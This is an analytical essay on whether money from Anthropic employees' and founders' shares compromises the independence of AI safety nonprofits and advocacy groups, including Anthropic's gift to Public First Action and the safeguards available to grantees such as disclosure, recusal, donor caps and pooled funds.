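1. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was one of the most important problems.
2. Some of them went to work for AI companies, including Anthropic, and became rich.
3. They give their money to organisations that the same movement recommends.
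4. Some of those organisations evaluate the companies that made the donors rich.

The critic calls this "Moloch", a blogger's name for bad outcomes that a group's incentives produce even though no member wants them. On this view, a group is captured once its funding has damaged its ability to publish findings that would hurt the funder, even if it hasn't found any yet. Similarly, a drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs has created a problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

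This definition is useful because outsiders can sometimes get the evidence it requires. Nobody can observe what a think tank would have written with different donors, but its accounts might show whether it could survive losing its current ones. However, accounts don't show whether a director is willing to offend a donor. A director with two years of savings may still be afraid to, while another may publish a damaging report even if the organisation has to close. The definition could also cover nearly every charity with one large donor, including many that have never softened their work to please that donor.

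Another forum user objected that the Moloch metaphor describes people who are trapped, whereas Anthropic is making "an active and unforced decision to make things worse". The critic replied that the distinction hardly mattered to the essay's argument, which was about what happens when Anthropic's employees fund the groups that oversee it.

The more serious difficulty is that thousands of employees might not all want the same thing. The critic accepts this, and even thinks some may support groups close to PauseAI, but expects shared friends, advisers and financial interests to push most of the money the same way. Transformer also says it is reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI will get little of it.

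They may be right about most of the money, but pause groups need only a small share of it. PauseAI US has a yearly budget of about $440,000, which one Anthropic employee could cover by selling about 3,600 shares at the December price. Several employees have signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, so one of them might plausibly do this. Elmore has had much less success with Coefficient Giving, where a few people decide what to fund. The new money could therefore make the field as a whole more dependent on Anthropic while making it easier for the company's harshest critics to find a donor.

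If the worry is right, the critic predicted, money from Anthropic shares should make up more than about 40 percent of funding for AI safety non-profits within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The critic would admit to being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. The 40 percent figure alone would show only where the money came from. Slower growth among the groups that recommend limits would be better evidence that donors were choosing groups by their positions, but it wouldn't show that any group had changed its position.

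### What if the donors have sold their shares?

Someone who has sold her Anthropic shares no longer gains when the company does. Suppose an engineer leaves Anthropic, sells all her stock and gives the cash to a foundation whose board she doesn't choose. If a pause halved Anthropic's value the next day, neither she nor the foundation would lose money. She may still be fond of her old colleagues, but her donation gives a think tank no more reason to protect Anthropic than a donation from someone with no ties to the company. This is the best answer to the critic, and it already applies to some people. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares.

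The reply isn't true of the founders, who each sold only about 1.4 percent of their shares in the offering. The Associated Press reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the reply doesn't apply to them yet either.

Selling their ordinary shares wouldn't end the founders' control of the company. The special share that gives them a majority of the votes on general matters has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so a founder could presumably sell every ordinary share and still help run Anthropic.

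Donors can keep some control over shares they give away. Dario Amodei can still vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, according to Financial Express. Until a fund sells its shares, the charities that hope for its grants will have more to gain if Anthropic does well.

So the reply depends on what the donor has given up. It works for a former employee who has sold all their shares and lets someone else choose the grants. It works only partly for a current employee who has sold, because they no longer have the financial motive but still have a job and friends at the company. It doesn't work for a founder who pledges shares, keeps them for ten years and picks the recipients himself, even if he sincerely means to give the money away.

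### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

In early 2026 Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards and can lobby freely. The group also passes money to three super PACs. Many newspapers assumed that the gift would help elect politicians who favour stricter rules.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its money to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor the group had corrected press reports that suggested otherwise. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer thought the confusion had probably helped Public First Action by making it look like a match for the much richer opposing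 super PAC.

The restriction also limits election spending less than it seems to. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a group of this kind has to keep election work below about half of its spending. If Public First Action raised $20 million from other donors and nothing from Anthropic, it could spend a little under $10 million on elections. If it also spent $20 million from Anthropic on educating the public, it could spend nearly all of the other $20 million on elections, about twice as much, without using any of Anthropic's money on campaigns.

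The sources of the election money are mostly secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by April 2026. Because of the restriction, this money must have come from donors other than Anthropic, and the group declined to name them. Six people had given directly to the super PACs, so their names became public. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there. The unnamed donors may also include Anthropic staff, or they may all be unconnected to the company.

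None of this shows that Anthropic changed what Public First Action asks for. The group wants AI companies to be more transparent, and Anthropic had endorsed a California law along those lines, so Anthropic appears to have chosen a group that already agreed with it. A better test would be a bill that Anthropic opposed and Public First Action would normally support. If the group stayed silent on that bill, the $20 million would be an obvious possible explanation.

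Transformer, which names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, exposed something awkward about Anthropic. That counts against the idea that the money keeps all recipients quiet. But Transformer was criticising secrecy, which Anthropic could fix with a press release. An article arguing that Anthropic should shut down would be a harder test, as would the same reporting in a few years if Anthropic's founders had by then become large donors to Coefficient Giving.

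### How can a group protect itself?

The easiest safeguard is disclosure. In its article on Anthropic's donors, Transformer disclosed its ties to Coefficient Giving, to Longview and to one of the people it quoted. Coefficient Giving also publishes its grants by default. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a grantee, but the grantee's director still has just as much to lose by annoying the donor. Donations may also become harder to trace, because Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds such as Daffy, and public filings generally list gifts from these accounts under the provider's name. If a think tank got half its budget from Anthropic employees this way, outsiders would know only if the think tank told them.

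Some funders rely on recusal, where a person with a conflict lets someone else decide. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy could require staff to do this, and Jaan Tallinn leaves most decisions at the Survival and Flourishing Fund to others. Recusal works only if somebody without the conflict can take over. A grantmaker whose wife works at Anthropic can pass the decision to a colleague. But if most of Coefficient Giving's AI money came from Anthropic's founders, the colleague would also have a reason to keep the founders happy.

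METR has a stricter rule and refuses money from AI companies and from people who work at the frontier ones, which would exclude gifts from Anthropic's founders and current staff. The rule doesn't obviously cover a former employee who still owns shares, or a pooled fund that includes such people's money. METR also still needs Anthropic's cooperation to test the company's models. As more of the field's money comes from Anthropic, refusing it will rule out a larger share of the available funding. METR is well known enough to find other donors, but a new think tank might have to choose between taking the money and closing.

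A group could also cap the share of its budget it accepts from any one donor. Wild Animal Initiative's director told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, but the governance groups in this dispute don't seem to have published formal caps. One reason may be that a cap can force a group to turn down money. With $4 million from other sources and a 20 percent cap, a group can accept only $1 million from a donor who offers $10 million.

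Caps on each donor's share also work badly when the donors' money comes from the same company. If each of Anthropic's seven founders gave a group 10 percent of its income, none of them would exceed a 20 percent cap, but 70 percent of the group's income would come from Anthropic shares. A useful cap would have to treat the founders as one donor.

Long grants make it safer for a group to criticize its funder. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research about twelve times what it had spent in the previous year, and FAR AI got a three-year grant. A group with that much money can annoy its funder in the first year and still have time to find another. This protection wears off by the last year, when the director is thinking about renewal again and needs it. It is also weaker if the donor can stop the payments halfway, because the grant then works like a series of short ones.

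The donor should also give cash rather than shares. Transformer recalled the charities that had counted on promised grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation before his company, FTX, collapsed. Anthropic has a real product and revenue, but the value of a promised gift of its shares still depends on their price when they are sold. A group that keeps donated shares also becomes an investor in Anthropic.

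The last safeguard is a pooled fund, in which many donors put in money and a separate board chooses the grants, so grantees don't have to please any particular donor. Coefficient Giving's funds pool donors' money, but Moskovitz and Cari Tuna sit on its boards, so the people who decide aren't independent of the largest donor. Even a fully independent board would know that donors can stop contributing if it supports groups they dislike. A pooled fund would be safest if its donors gave the money permanently and had no say in choosing the board.

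Anthropic could set up its Public Benefit Fund like this. So far it has said the fund will be a company it wholly owns. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't settled who would choose the beneficiaries of their plans or how open they would be about it. Anthropic has promised to explain in the coming months how the fund will be governed.
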